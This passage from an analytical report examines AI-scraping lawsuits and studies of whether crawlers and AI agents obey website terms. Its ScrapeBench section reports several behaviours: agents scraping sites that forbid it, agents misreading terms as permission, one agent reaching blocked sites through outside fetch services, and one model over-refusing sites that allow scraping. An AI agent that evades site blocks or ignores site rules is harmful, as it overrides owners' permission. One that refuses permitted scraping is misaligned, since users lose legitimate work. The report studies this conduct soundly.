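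Apart from copyright, the trespass claim has a problem with showing harm. Reddit alleges that the bots diminished its server capacity and would cause further damage "if continued or replicated unchecked". This resembles the reasoning that won eBay its injunction in 2000 and that California's highest court narrowed three years later in *Intel v. Hamidi*. Reddit pays its delivery networks by volume, so every request costs it something. But Alsup dismissed X's first trespass claim for alleging harm without supporting facts, and X revived it only by alleging specific traffic shares, server failures and spending. A figure of 100,000 visits won't be enough for Reddit unless it can show much heavier scraping at other times.

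If the case gets past the demurrer, discovery could settle several of these questions. Anthropic's crawl records would show which bots visited, how fast they worked and whether they got past a block. Its training records could show whether it collected Reddit's text from the site or from someone else's archive. Reddit would also have to produce evidence, including on how long it tolerated crawling before it began selling licences. Similar evidence helped hiQ preserve its waiver defence against LinkedIn.

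### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

Four months after Thompson's order, a federal judge in Manhattan rejected the unjust enrichment argument that Thompson had accepted. In October 2025 Reddit had sued the AI search company Perplexity and three scraping companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit alleges that the scrapers copied its posts from Google's search results and that Perplexity used SerpApi's service to feed its answers. The companies did not scrape Reddit's own site. According to the complaint, as quoted in Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), the scraping covered almost three billion results pages in two weeks of July 2025, or about 2,500 a second.

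Google protects its search results with SearchGuard, which uses browser challenges and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from software. SerpApi allegedly got past SearchGuard by using proxy servers and imitating human visitors. Reddit sued under section 1201 of the DMCA, which bans circumventing technical protections, and under New York law for unjust enrichment, unfair competition and civil conspiracy. It did not sue for breach of contract, which would have been difficult because the scrapers were using Google's site, not Reddit's.

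Most of Reddit's case survived dismissal on July 31, 2026, according to the title of Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* explains that the common-law claims did worst. The judge held that copyright law preempted the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims because both were essentially about unauthorised copying, and the alleged circumvention did not make them different in kind. The conspiracy claim survived, but only because the defendants had allegedly agreed to violate the DMCA.

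Thompson had treated evasion of safeguards as an extra element, and the New York judge did not. The New York ruling is the better guide to whether the preemption defence will succeed, because the judge was deciding whether the claims should fail and had no presumption in Reddit's favour. It is a less certain guide for California, because the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in New York, takes a broader view of preemption. That view defeated Genius's suit against Google. Reddit's complaint against Anthropic also alleges broken terms and false statements, which were not part of the New York case.

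Reddit did much better under the DMCA. The defendants argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to pages that any person can read. The judge disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a door for residents and keeps other visitors out. SerpApi also argued that search snippets are too short for copyright to protect, but the judge confined that rule to names, titles and slogans of a few words. The judge also allowed the claim against Perplexity, because it allegedly ran the queries and set their parameters. A developer that hires a scraping company may therefore be at legal risk too.

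Reddit also had to show that it could sue over posts that mostly belong to its users. The company had written tens of thousands of posts and comments itself, and section 1203 of the DMCA gives a claim to "any person injured" by a violation. The judge also accepted as injuries that SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence and that the scraping undermined Reddit's deletion feature, which helps users talk candidly about subjects such as addiction and mental health. Reddit lost one DMCA claim, under section 1201(b), because that section covers tools for defeating limits on what people do with a work once they have access to it, and SearchGuard only controls access.

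Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt before the ruling that the lawsuit was an attack on the open internet. He objected that Reddit was suing over Google's pages and other people's copyrights, and that its reading of the law would threaten search engines and archives. The court answered his objection about who may sue, but his worry about the consequences remains reasonable. An archive that gets past a CAPTCHA on a public page could face the same claim as a company selling search data, even if it has harmed no server and accepted no terms. Courts also disagree somewhat about who can bring these cases. A federal judge in California dismissed Google's own DMCA claims against SerpApi because Google had not described the terms of its licences in enough detail, whereas Reddit had pleaded specific restrictions in its agreement with Google.

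### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

Most websites have no protection against crawlers stronger than robots.txt, and another New York ruling shows how little that helps under the DMCA. Ziff Davis, the publisher of Mashable, CNET and PCMag, sued OpenAI for training on its articles. It alleged that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, kept copying its sites despite instructions in their robots.txt files. Judge Stein dismissed the DMCA claim over robots.txt on December 15, 2025. According to the Canadian copyright lawyer Barry Sookman, Stein compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't stop people from walking on the lawn.

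Under the statute, a measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, a visitor must use information, a process or a treatment authorised by the copyright owner to get in. A crawler that never opens robots.txt still receives the page, whereas software that ignores SearchGuard gets no results.

Ziff Davis tried to save the claim by adding allegations to its complaint. It alleged that OpenAI had publicly encouraged website owners to use robots.txt against GPTBot, found that compliance was getting in the way of its work, and then reconfigured the bot to ignore the files. Three days after his first ruling, Stein refused to allow the amendment. He reasoned that even if the allegations were true, the files worked only when a bot's maker chose to obey them.

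Ziff Davis's allegations are serious, but they would fit a claim about misleading statements better than one under a law against bypassing access controls. Reddit's unfair competition claim against Anthropic relies on alleged misrepresentation, which Thompson thought took the claim outside copyright. Whether other plaintiffs can bring similar claims may depend on state law, since California's statute on unfair business practices is unusually broad.

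Ziff Davis also lost its unjust enrichment claim. Stein held that copyright law preempted it, following two rulings by federal judges in California, *Doe 1 v. GitHub* and *Anderson v. Stability AI*, in suits by programmers and artists over AI training. His ruling left Ziff Davis with claims under federal statutes, including contributory copyright infringement, removal of copyright notices and dilution of the Mashable trademark.

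The two New York rulings give website owners a clear incentive to block scrapers with technical barriers instead of just asking them to stay away. This suits a large company better than a small site like the cooking forum. A robots.txt file is free and human visitors don't notice it, while a bot-detection system costs money to run and interrupts readers with puzzles.

### Open-source licences

Programmers sued in 2022 in *Doe v. GitHub* over Copilot, a coding assistant that GitHub and its owner Microsoft built with OpenAI. Copilot was trained on public code on GitHub, much of it under open-source licences. These licences let anyone copy the code on conditions, which commonly include keeping the author's name and the licence text. The programmers alleged that Copilot reproduced code without either.

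This puts their contract claim in a better position than most. They had already given everyone permission to copy their code, so they are complaining about missing credit, and copyright law has no general right to credit that would duplicate the licence's promise. Judge Jon Tigar let the licence claim go ahead in 2023. At first he did not allow a claim for damages, because the programmers had not alleged that Copilot had reproduced any of their own code, but they could still seek an injunction. Most people who sue over a licence would face a similar difficulty, because a model can learn from millions of programs without repeating a recognisable piece of any particular one.

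In January 2024 Tigar dismissed the unjust enrichment claim and related state claims because they mainly concerned unauthorised reproduction. Later that year he dismissed a claim under the federal DMCA about the removal of copyright notices and allowed the programmers to appeal that ruling to the Ninth Circuit. He paused the rest of the case, including the surviving licence claim, during the appeal.

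### Canadian publishers and OpenAI

Canada's Copyright Act has no counterpart to section 301, so publishers there can sue for breach of their terms without facing the defence that dominates the American cases. In November 2024 a group of news organisations, including the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail, Postmedia and the public broadcaster CBC, sued OpenAI in Ontario for copyright infringement, breach of their websites' terms of use, circumvention of technical protections and unjust enrichment. Sookman notes that their argument about robots.txt resembles Ziff Davis's failed argument, and thinks a Canadian court might refer to the American rulings because the two countries' laws on technical protections are similar.

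The publishers still have to prove that OpenAI agreed to the terms. They can point to a 2011 British Columbia decision about Zoocasa, a property search site that kept copying listings from Century 21 Canada's website after learning of its terms. The judge held that this conduct amounted to acceptance, much as the Second Circuit had reasoned in *Register.com v. Verio*. But the judge awarded only $1,000 and an injunction for the breach. If the Ontario court follows the same approach, the contract claim might be more useful to the publishers for stopping the scraping than for recovering money.

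OpenAI argued that the dispute did not belong in Ontario, but in November 2025 the court ruled that the case could go ahead there. Like Thompson's order, the ruling settled where the case would be heard and left the contract claim undecided. It also showed that a developer can't always choose where it defends its crawling. A company that collects text from websites worldwide may face contract claims in places where American copyright law offers no protection.

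### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about a shopping agent, not the copying of text for training. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, search for products and place an order. Amazon says it told Perplexity to stop and that Comet was disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. In November 2025, it sued under the CFAA and California's computer crime statute. Amazon's terms restrict automated access, but it did not sue for breach of contract.

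Perplexity answered that an agent acting on a customer's instructions should have the same access as the customer. The Ninth Circuit had rejected a similar argument in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, holding that members' permission did not authorize access once Facebook had told Power to stop. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on similar reasoning, distinguishing the customer's consent from Amazon's. Within days, the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold while Perplexity appealed.

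The comparison with Power Ventures is close but imperfect. Power Ventures used members' accounts to promote itself to their friends, which few members would have done by hand, whereas Comet's assistant buys what the customer asked it to buy. Pattison and colleagues would treat that difference as a reason to change the rules for agents. But Amazon also has an interest in how people shop, partly because agents don't look at its advertisements, and the only question under the statute is whether Amazon authorised the access.

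### The outcomes so far

| Suit | Private-law claims | Claims under other statutes | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit v. Anthropic (California, 2025) | Contract, unjust enrichment, trespass, interference and unfair competition undecided | None | State judge heard the demurrer in August 2026 |
| Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity (New York, 2025) | Unjust enrichment and unfair competition dismissed; conspiracy survived | Section 1201(a) claims survived; section 1201(b) claim dismissed | Went ahead after the July 2026 ruling |
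| Ziff Davis v. OpenAI (New York, 2025) | Unjust enrichment dismissed | Robots.txt claim dismissed; several copyright and trademark claims survived | Went ahead on the surviving claims |
| Doe v. GitHub (California, 2022) | Licence claim survived; unjust enrichment and related claims dismissed | DMCA claim over copyright notices dismissed | Paused in 2024 for an appeal |
| Toronto Star v. OpenAI (Ontario, 2024) | Terms of use and unjust enrichment undecided | Copyright and circumvention claims undecided | Court accepted the case in November 2025 |
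| Amazon v. Perplexity (California, 2025) | None | Claims under the CFAA and California's computer crime law | Injunction of March 2026 put on hold during an appeal |

These six suits contain thirteen private-law claims, including Reddit's claim under California's unfair competition statute and counting the state claims that Tigar dismissed together in the GitHub case as one. Judges dismissed four claims as preempted and allowed two to go ahead. The other seven are undecided, and none has reached judgment. Three of the four dismissed claims were for unjust enrichment, a setback for website owners because that claim describes their grievance best and doesn't require them to prove a contract. Contract claims have fared better, but only Tigar has ruled on whether one can proceed, and his case concerned licences that programmers had attached to their own work.

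The only order in the table that required a developer to stop doing something was Amazon's injunction, which rests on computer crime statutes. Reddit's strongest claims against Perplexity are also statutory. Contract and tort claims have so far cost AI developers legal fees and created uncertainty, but they have not led any court to order a developer to delete data or change its crawler.

A count like this depends on which cases it includes, and adding *Anderson v. Stability AI* would increase the number of dismissals. Each trial judge's ruling also counts equally, although none of these judges has to follow the others. The count covers only the claims that plaintiffs chose to plead. Reddit did not plead contract in its New York case, and Amazon did not plead it at all. Lawyers who expect a claim to be preempted may never bring it, so the dismissals probably understate how often preemption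 protects developers.

Published rulings also overrepresent federal courts, whose opinions are easy to find. State trial judges often rule briefly or without a published opinion, and even the federal transcript in Reddit's case was unavailable to the public until July 2026. Settlements are even harder to count. If the mediation between Reddit and Anthropic had succeeded in August 2025, the most important case in the table would have produced no ruling, and Anthropic might now be paying for a licence like those that Google and OpenAI signed. The table also omits developers that stopped crawling after a letter, and small websites that found Anthropic's or OpenAI's bots in their logs but could not afford a lawyer.

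## Whether crawlers and AI agents obey website terms

A developer that fears a lawsuit may start respecting a site's rules before a court orders it to. Courts have ordered very little so far, so if these suits constrain developers, the effect should show in how their crawlers and AI agents behave. Crawlers collect pages in bulk, usually to train a model or build a search index. AI agents and assistants fetch particular pages at a user's request. Researchers have mostly studied both through server logs, which record each request a website receives, but the most detailed evidence on agents comes from an experiment.

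### ScrapeBench

Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *SCRAPEBENCH*, tested whether agents comply with websites' rules on scraping. They took the 3,000 most visited websites of February 2026 and removed adult sites, sites mostly in languages other than English, sites that visitors in the US cannot reach, and sites that allow scraping on conditions, such as for non-commercial use. Of the remaining 1,895 sites, 1,626 forbid scraping in their terms of service, their robots.txt file or both, and 269 do not.

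Six agents were then told to scrape the landing page of every site. They ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot, Alibaba and xAI. Each agent had only a tool for fetching web pages, which it could use up to five times per site. An agent complied with a ban if it fetched nothing except the terms and robots.txt. On the 269 permissive sites, the same behavior counted as over-refusal.

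The researchers repeated the job with eight versions of the instruction. The mildest was a bare request. The strongest included the full text of the site's rules and a warning that disobeying them might be a breach of contract or a violation of the CFAA. Another version told the agent to ignore the rules. The table shows the share of the 1,626 sites whose rules forbade the job that each agent left alone under four of the eight instructions. The last row shows the results for people who did a similar task.

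| | Bare request | Links to the rules | Full text and legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near zero | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near zero | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near zero | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near zero | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near zero | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
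| People | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | Not tested |

When given only a bare request, which is close to what most users will type, the agents scraped nearly everything. Adding a remark that most websites have policies on scraping made no real difference, but including the rules in the prompt did. When the researchers pasted in the rules without a legal warning, Claude complied on 83.6 percent of the sites that forbid scraping, Gemini on 75.2 percent and GPT on 73.9 percent. GPT complied less often when they added the warning, and Qwen hardly responded to any of these changes.

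When told to "ignore the website's robots.txt and terms of use", Claude refused to scrape 98.5 percent of the sites that allow scraping, so its 99.7 percent in the last column doesn't show that it respects website terms. It was reacting to the wording of the instruction, whatever the site's rules were. With the rules pasted in, Claude refused only 8.2 percent of the permissive sites and Gemini 1.5 percent, so both could tell which sites allowed scraping when they had the text.

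When given links, four of the six agents opened robots.txt on at least 99 percent of the sites that forbade scraping, and then mostly scraped anyway. Imperial and colleagues examined 1,260 violations to find out why. The agents had given a reason in 535 of them, fewer than half. In about 70 percent of those 535, the agent had found nothing against scraping in robots.txt and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5 percent, it had misread the terms as permission. An agent's stated reason may not be the real cause of what it did.

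The same model could also act in opposite ways when it was unable to read a site's terms. On Microsoft's site, the link supposedly leading to the terms opened a page about recycling. Claude noted that it could not check the real terms and scraped the landing page, which Microsoft forbids. On Budget's car rental site, it could not load the terms either, but it declined to scrape the site, although Budget does not forbid it.

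These results probably overstate the amount of serious law-breaking. The researchers treated a ban on copying or reproducing content as a ban on scraping, but such bans are common boilerplate, and copyright law may override them, as it did in X's suit against Bright Data. Each agent fetched one public page at a time, which would put little load on a server. Pattison and colleagues, who argue that a user's agent should be able to go wherever the user can, would see little wrong with many of these visits. The experiment did not test whether any of the terms were legally binding, and Imperial and colleagues do not claim that any particular visit broke the law.

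The developers have since replaced all six models, so the percentages describe software that fewer and fewer people use. The method still works on newer models. The low scores under the bare request don't seem to reflect a lack of ability, since most of the agents did far better once they had the text. A developer could put the rules into the prompt automatically, and the researchers suggest that law might require something like it, because ordinary users won't paste in a site's terms themselves. They also point out that somebody can paste in false terms.

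In the experiment, GPT-5.2 fetched 409 of the 1,895 sites through outside services that read a page and pass it on, in some cases after the site had blocked the agent. In Reddit's case against Anthropic, an allegation of evading safeguards helped keep the claims outside copyright law. If an agent gets around a block on its own initiative, the website could make the same argument against the developer, even if the developer never planned any evasion.

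### How people behaved

The 180 human participants lived in the United States and were split into six groups of 30. Each group saw sites that either forbade or permitted scraping and received one of three instructions. Every participant clicked to choose whether to scrape each of fifteen websites. The click only displayed a saved copy of the page, so nobody scraped anything.

Imperial and colleagues write in their abstract that people complied at rates comparable to the agents'. That is hard to reconcile with the results for the bare request, under which people left 48.9 percent of the forbidding sites alone and five of the agents left almost none alone. But people given that request were poor at telling the sites apart. They also refused 38.9 percent of the permissive sites, and the study's screen gave them no access to either site's rules, so much of their compliance was general caution.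 They earned a flat nine dollars whatever they clicked, and an employee whose boss is waiting for the data might be less cautious.

Links and legal warnings seemed to raise compliance slightly, to 57.3 and then 65.1 percent. The paper reports this rise as highly significant, but its test treats all 1,350 decisions as independent, even though people tended to answer similarly across sites. The researchers estimate that this clustering inflates the variance by a factor of 5.69. Dividing their test statistic of 24.19 by that factor gives about 4.3, below the 6.0 needed for significance at the usual 5 percent level. The study is therefore weak evidence that warnings change people's behavior, though it leaves little doubt that people hesitate more than agents do without guidance.

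On sites whose terms contained a prohibition, people who opened the terms complied 67.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.7 percent for those who didn't. Reading the terms may have persuaded some people to comply, or cautious people may be more likely to read them.

### Bans that appear only in the terms

Of the 1,626 sites that forbid scraping, 1,024 do so only in their terms of service, 501 in both their terms and robots.txt, and 101 only in robots.txt. If a crawler followed robots.txt but never checked terms of service, its developer could truthfully say that the crawler honours robots.txt, even though it would ignore the bans on 63 percent of these sites.

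The same gap between policies and robots.txt exists among sites that object specifically to AI. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, by Cui, Zha and colleagues, identified 98 websites whose policies forbid using their content to train AI models. Only 43 of them fully blocked OpenAI's crawler GPTBot in robots.txt, and 18, including the magazine *Dwell*, allowed every AI bot that the researchers checked. FineWeb, a public training dataset, contained almost 200,000 pages from 75 sites in a slightly larger group of 108.

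*AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) reports that 94 percent of nearly 13 million websites served a robots.txt file in July 2025. But some owners don't know what the file does or can't change it. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 203 artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* and found that 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. They also examined 1,182 artists' websites, most of them hosted by eight companies. Only one of those companies' plans, the paid version of Wix, lets customers edit the file. Squarespace has a button for keeping AI crawlers out, and 49 of the 293 artists on Squarespace had used it.

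Even large publishers get robots.txt syntax wrong. Cui and colleagues found 74 sites that had typed an asterisk where the standard requires a slash, which can let in the bot the owner meant to exclude. Mashable, whose owner sued OpenAI, inserted new lines for AI crawlers in the middle of older rules, which opened some pages to Google's AI training.

If a site's robots.txt file doesn't prohibit scraping, a developer cannot safely assume that the owner consents, because many owners have prohibited it elsewhere or had no way to prohibit it in that file. But a ban that only a human reader will find does little to prove that the developer knew of the terms, so the sites most exposed to scraping often have the weakest contract claims.

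### What server logs record

Liu and colleagues tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt by building two small websites, one that barred every bot and one that barred AI crawlers by name. They logged all visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited on their own. Seven did not fetch the pages, including GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and the crawler of Common Crawl, whose archive many developers train on. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and fetched the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once without reading the file.

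The researchers also asked AI assistants to open the two sites. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products read robots.txt and stopped. ChatGPT's app store also offers apps that fetch pages with crawlers run by outside companies. Of 23 such crawlers, one properly obeyed the file and 20 never requested it.

If the threat of lawsuits deters violations, well-known companies with assets to lose should obey more often than obscure ones. The difference between the built-in assistants and the apps fits this prediction, and the comparison is fairly clean because both fetch a page at a user's request. Bytespider doesn't fit, since ByteDance is well known and has assets to lose. Concern for reputation would explain the pattern equally well, because a famous company that ignores robots.txt gets bad press and website owners can block its crawler by name.

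ClaudeBot's compliance on the test sites doesn't settle Reddit's complaint about Anthropic, even though the logs cover part of the same period. A crawler might behave differently on Reddit, which has years of conversation, than on two new sites with nothing worth taking. The requests are also hard to attribute. Anyone can put the name ClaudeBot on a request, and Anthropic did not publish its crawler's internet addresses, so Liu and colleagues had to rely on addresses that other people associated with it. The same objection may apply to Reddit's own logs.

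Small differences in set-up can reverse the result of a test of whether a bot obeys robots.txt. On March 28, 2025, Cui and colleagues asked ChatGPT to summarise a page on their own server. Their robots.txt allowed ChatGPT-User everywhere except the folder containing that page. The server log shows that the bot requested robots.txt and then, within the same second, the forbidden page. A few months earlier, Liu and colleagues had seen the same bot obey a ban on a whole site. OpenAI may have changed the bot, or the bot may handle partial bans badly, and one visit is not enough to tell which. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) reports that other researchers, who deliberately varied robots.txt files, found that compliance depends on both the bot and the rule.

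Cui and colleagues also tested whether developers had trained on forbidden pages. They gave models sentences from sites that bar AI crawlers and prompted them for the next sentence. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro very closely matched 112 of 1,796 sentences. This is limited evidence of a breach. The articles dated from before May 10, 2023, and OpenAI and Google announced the crawler names that sites use to refuse them only later that year, so a developer could have collected the text before the ban existed. For commercial models, the prompt also supplied the words of the missing sentence, which makes it easier for a model to produce a match without having trained on the page.

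TollBit's logs from many websites give a broader picture, but the company has a commercial interest in the results because it helps publishers charge AI companies for access. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26 percent of AI bots' requests in the second quarter of 2025 violated robots.txt, four times the earlier rate of about 3.3 percent. TollBit's figure for the last quarter of that year was 30 percent, according to Digiday. Its report on the first half of 2026, covered by PPC Land (2026), found that about 15 percent of identified page-fetching agents in Europe broke the rules.

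These figures don't form a trend line, because the first two cover all AI bots and the last covers only agents that fetch pages for users, in one region. TollBit's data also comes from publishers that already worry about bots. Still, both its data and the controlled tests show that bots disobey often enough to matter, especially those that fetch pages on request.

Bot traffic strains small institutions more than large ones. The Engelberg Center, a New York University centre for innovation law, surveyed organisations that keep collections online. Many noticed the bots only when heavy bot traffic took their service offline, and robots.txt did not protect them. Such outages are the kind of harm that a trespass claim requires. But few of these organisations had tracked bot traffic beforehand, so most would have trouble showing a court what was normal. Some bots also hide where they come from.

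Server logs also fail to identify the newest agents. Pattison and colleagues describe tools such as OpenClaw that control a user's own browser, already logged in to the user's accounts, so the traffic can look like a person's. The website can also have a stronger contract claim than it would over any crawler, because the account's owner has usually clicked "I agree", though it could bring that claim more readily against the user than against the company that made the model. Websites can also act without going to court. Nikita Bier, head of product at X, threatened to ban users who experiment with this kind of automation.

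### How fast sites added restrictions

Website owners began restricting AI crawlers before most of the lawsuits were filed. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues audited the websites behind widely used training datasets. Between April 2023 and April 2024, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers grew from covering almost none of the text in those datasets to covering more than 5 percent, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process. Among the most actively maintained sites, the share was more than a quarter, according to the summary in *terms.txt* (2026). *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reports that OpenAI's crawlers faced more restrictions than any other developer's.

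Later counts show that the number of sites with rules for AI crawlers surged and then grew more slowly. Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 popular websites from October 2022 to October 2024 and found that bans jumped after OpenAI announced its crawlers in 2023. By October 2024, 12 to 14 percent of the largest sites and 8 to 10 percent of the others completely barred at least one AI crawler. Cui and colleagues, who tracked a smaller group of top sites until April 2025, found that the number naming AI bots grew by 60 percent in the year to March 2024 and by 17 percent over the next thirteen months.

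In the most recent count, by Imperial and colleagues, 602 of 1,895 sites (32 percent) shut out all bots or named an AI crawler in robots.txt in early 2026. The sample and definition differ from those in the earlier studies, so the rise since 2024 may be smaller than it appears. The terms of 1,525 sites (80 percent) contained bans.

Liu and colleagues counted 484 sites that withdrew their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belong to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. For these companies, a ban was partly a bargaining position. Other sites block crawlers directly instead of relying on robots.txt. About 14 percent of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked crawlers that used Anthropic's names, and only 2 percent of those sites also barred both Anthropic crawlers in robots.txt.

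These counts show what website owners want, which is necessary background for judging the crawlers, but owners can add bans even if developers ignore them. It is also hard to tell why the counts change. Bans rose again after August 2024, and Liu and colleagues connect this with the EU's AI Act, whose draft code of practice asked developers to respect robots.txt. An analyst who looked only at lawsuits might have attributed the rise to the lawsuits.

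### Testing for the effect of a lawsuit

None of this research isolates the effect of a lawsuit on a crawler's behaviour. ScrapeBench compares instructions, the log studies compare bots, and the counts track websites over time. To measure that effect, a researcher would need data on the same crawler before and after the suit, and an estimate of how it would have behaved without the suit.

The usual approach is to compare the change with the change at developers that nobody sued. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's crawler fetched forbidden pages on 20 percent of its visits before a suit and 8 percent afterwards, while other developers' crawlers went from 18 to 12 percent:

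(20 − 8) − (18 − 12) = 6 percentage points

Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the suit, so it uses the 6-point fall among the other developers to estimate the effect of everything other than the suit.

That assumption fails if the lawsuit also deters companies that were not sued. If OpenAI becomes more careful because Reddit sued Anthropic, the method wrongly subtracts OpenAI's improvement from the estimated effect of the suit. In the invented example, the lawsuit might have caused the whole 12-point fall. The bias hides a suit's influence on companies that are not defendants, which is the effect that matters most here. Only a handful of large developers exist, and all watch the same cases, so there may be no unaffected comparison group.

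A researcher could instead compare how Anthropic's crawlers treat Reddit and similar forums before and after the suit, although this would measure caution towards one plaintiff rather than general obedience to website terms. It is also unclear when the comparison should start. Anthropic says that it blocked its crawler from Reddit more than a year before the suit, and a developer may change course when it first receives a complaint. A comparison that starts on the filing date would then find no effect, even if the threat of a suit had worked.

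Rulings are better dates than filings for testing whether lawsuits change the behavior of crawlers and agents, because nobody knows the result in advance. Amazon's case against Perplexity has two such dates, the injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent and the Ninth Circuit's suspension of that injunction days later. The Ninth Circuit has since vacated the injunction and sent the case back, according to the citation in Imperial and colleagues. If the agent's visits to Amazon stopped and resumed with the first two orders, that would be good evidence that Perplexity responds to injunctions. But Amazon, which has the logs, has little reason to publish them, and the few days between the orders leave little to measure. The test would also involve a claim under computer crime statutes, not a contract.

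Researchers have already used comparable methods to study web traffic. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* describes a study by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan that used the gradual rollout of Google's AI summaries, and differences between Wikipedia's language editions, to estimate how many readers Wikipedia lost because of the summaries. Zhao and Berman compared large news publishers that block AI crawlers with those that don't, and found that the publishers that block them had lower traffic. A study of lawsuits could follow the first design, using rulings in different courts instead of the rollout. For example, website owners in New York and California face different rules on whether copyright law overrides their terms.

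Even a careful study could mistake a change of method for obedience. A developer that has just lost a case can stop its own crawler and buy the same pages from a scraping company, as Reddit accuses Perplexity of doing through SerpApi. The logs would then show the developer's crawler complying, even though the developer was still getting the pages.

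## What statutes have required, and how private claims compare

Private plaintiffs sue under statutes as well as under contract and tort law. An author who sues for copyright infringement relies on an act of Congress that sets minimum damages for each infringed work. A website that sues over its terms of service relies on contract law and usually has to prove its own loss. That difference largely explains why statutory claims have cost AI developers so much more than contract claims. Statutory and judge-made claims also differ in what they can make a developer change, how quickly they work and whom they cover.

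### Damages for 100,000 visits

Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited its site more than 100,000 times. Suppose Reddit could prove exactly 100,000 unauthorised visits, each to a different page.

Contract damages put the plaintiff where it would have been if the defendant had kept its promise. If Anthropic had kept its promise by staying away, Reddit would have saved about $10 in delivery costs and received no fee. To recover more, Reddit has to show that Anthropic would have bought a licence rather than do without the posts. Even then, the price of that licence is uncertain. In 2023 Reddit began charging commercial users of its data interface 24 cents per 1,000 requests, or $24 for 100,000 requests. But that price did not include the right to train a model, which Reddit sells separately, and Reuters reported in 2024 that Google was paying about $60 million a year. California's Civil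 Code denies contract damages that are not "clearly ascertainable in both their nature and origin", and Anthropic could object that a range from $24 to $60 million does not meet that standard.

A website can try to avoid the problem by setting the amount of damages in its terms. Since November 2024, X's terms have required anyone who views more than a million posts in a day to pay $15,000 per million. The 100,000 visits would fall below that threshold. California courts generally enforce such clauses between businesses unless the amount was unreasonable when the parties agreed to it, but a scraper would still argue that copyright law overrides a charge for copying.

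A trespass to chattels claim would probably fail, because Reddit would have to show that the visits impaired its servers, and there are only about 300 a day.

Section 1201 of the DMCA lets a plaintiff choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, without proving how much it lost. For 100,000 acts, that is $20 million to $250 million. Reddit has not brought this claim against Anthropic. To succeed, it would have to show that Anthropic circumvented a real barrier, and a New York judge has held that robots.txt is not one. Damages on this scale would also require the court to count each visit as a separate act. Large-scale scraping can produce absurd totals under that approach. In Reddit's other case, where most of the DMCA claims survived, the scrapers allegedly took almost three billion pages of search results in two weeks, for which the statutory minimum would be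 almost $600 billion.

Statutory damages for copyright infringement run from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, however many times the defendant copied the work. An owner of 100,000 works could ask for between $75 million and $15 billion. But only someone who holds an exclusive right in a work can sue, and statutory damages generally require registration before the infringement began. Users own most Reddit posts and rarely register them. Reddit could claim these damages only for posts that it wrote itself and registered in time.

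| Claim | Measure of damages | 100,000 visits | Main difficulty for Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Provable loss | $10 to perhaps $60 million | Showing that Anthropic would have bought a licence |
| Trespass to chattels | Harm to the servers | Probably nothing | The load was too small |
| DMCA section 1201 | $200 to $2,500 per act | $20 million to $250 million | Showing that the bots got past a real barrier |
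| Copyright | $750 to $150,000 per work | $75 million to $15 billion, for an owner of registered works | Users own most of the posts |

Statutory damages work a little like the textbook multiplier, which raises damages to make up for violators who escape detection, but the correction is very rough. Delivering a page costs Reddit about a hundredth of a cent, and the DMCA's $200 minimum is about two million times that. Counting lost licence fees and broken promises to users as harm narrows the gap, but the $200 is not based on an estimate of how many scrapers escape detection.

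Lawyers' fees widen the difference for small plaintiffs and could alone decide whether the cooking forum sues. A judge may order the loser to pay the winner's fees in copyright and DMCA cases, but in an American contract case each side normally pays its own lawyers unless the contract provides otherwise.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge Alsup, who had dismissed X's copying claims against Bright Data a year earlier, ruled that training Claude on books was fair use. But he sent the company to trial over the pirated copies it had kept in a central library, as O'Brien (2025) reports in *Anthropic’s landmark copyright ruling is a victory for the AI industry*. Anthropic could therefore be liable for how it obtained the books, but not for training on them. Contract and trespass claims against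 scrapers also mainly concern how a developer obtains its data.

The parties agreed to settle in August 2025, four months before the trial date. Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 books, or about $3,000 each. Statutory damages explain why it agreed to pay so much. The ordinary minimum of $750 per book would have come to $362 million, and the maximum for wilful infringement to $72 billion. A new hardback costs perhaps $30, about a hundredth of the settlement amount per book.

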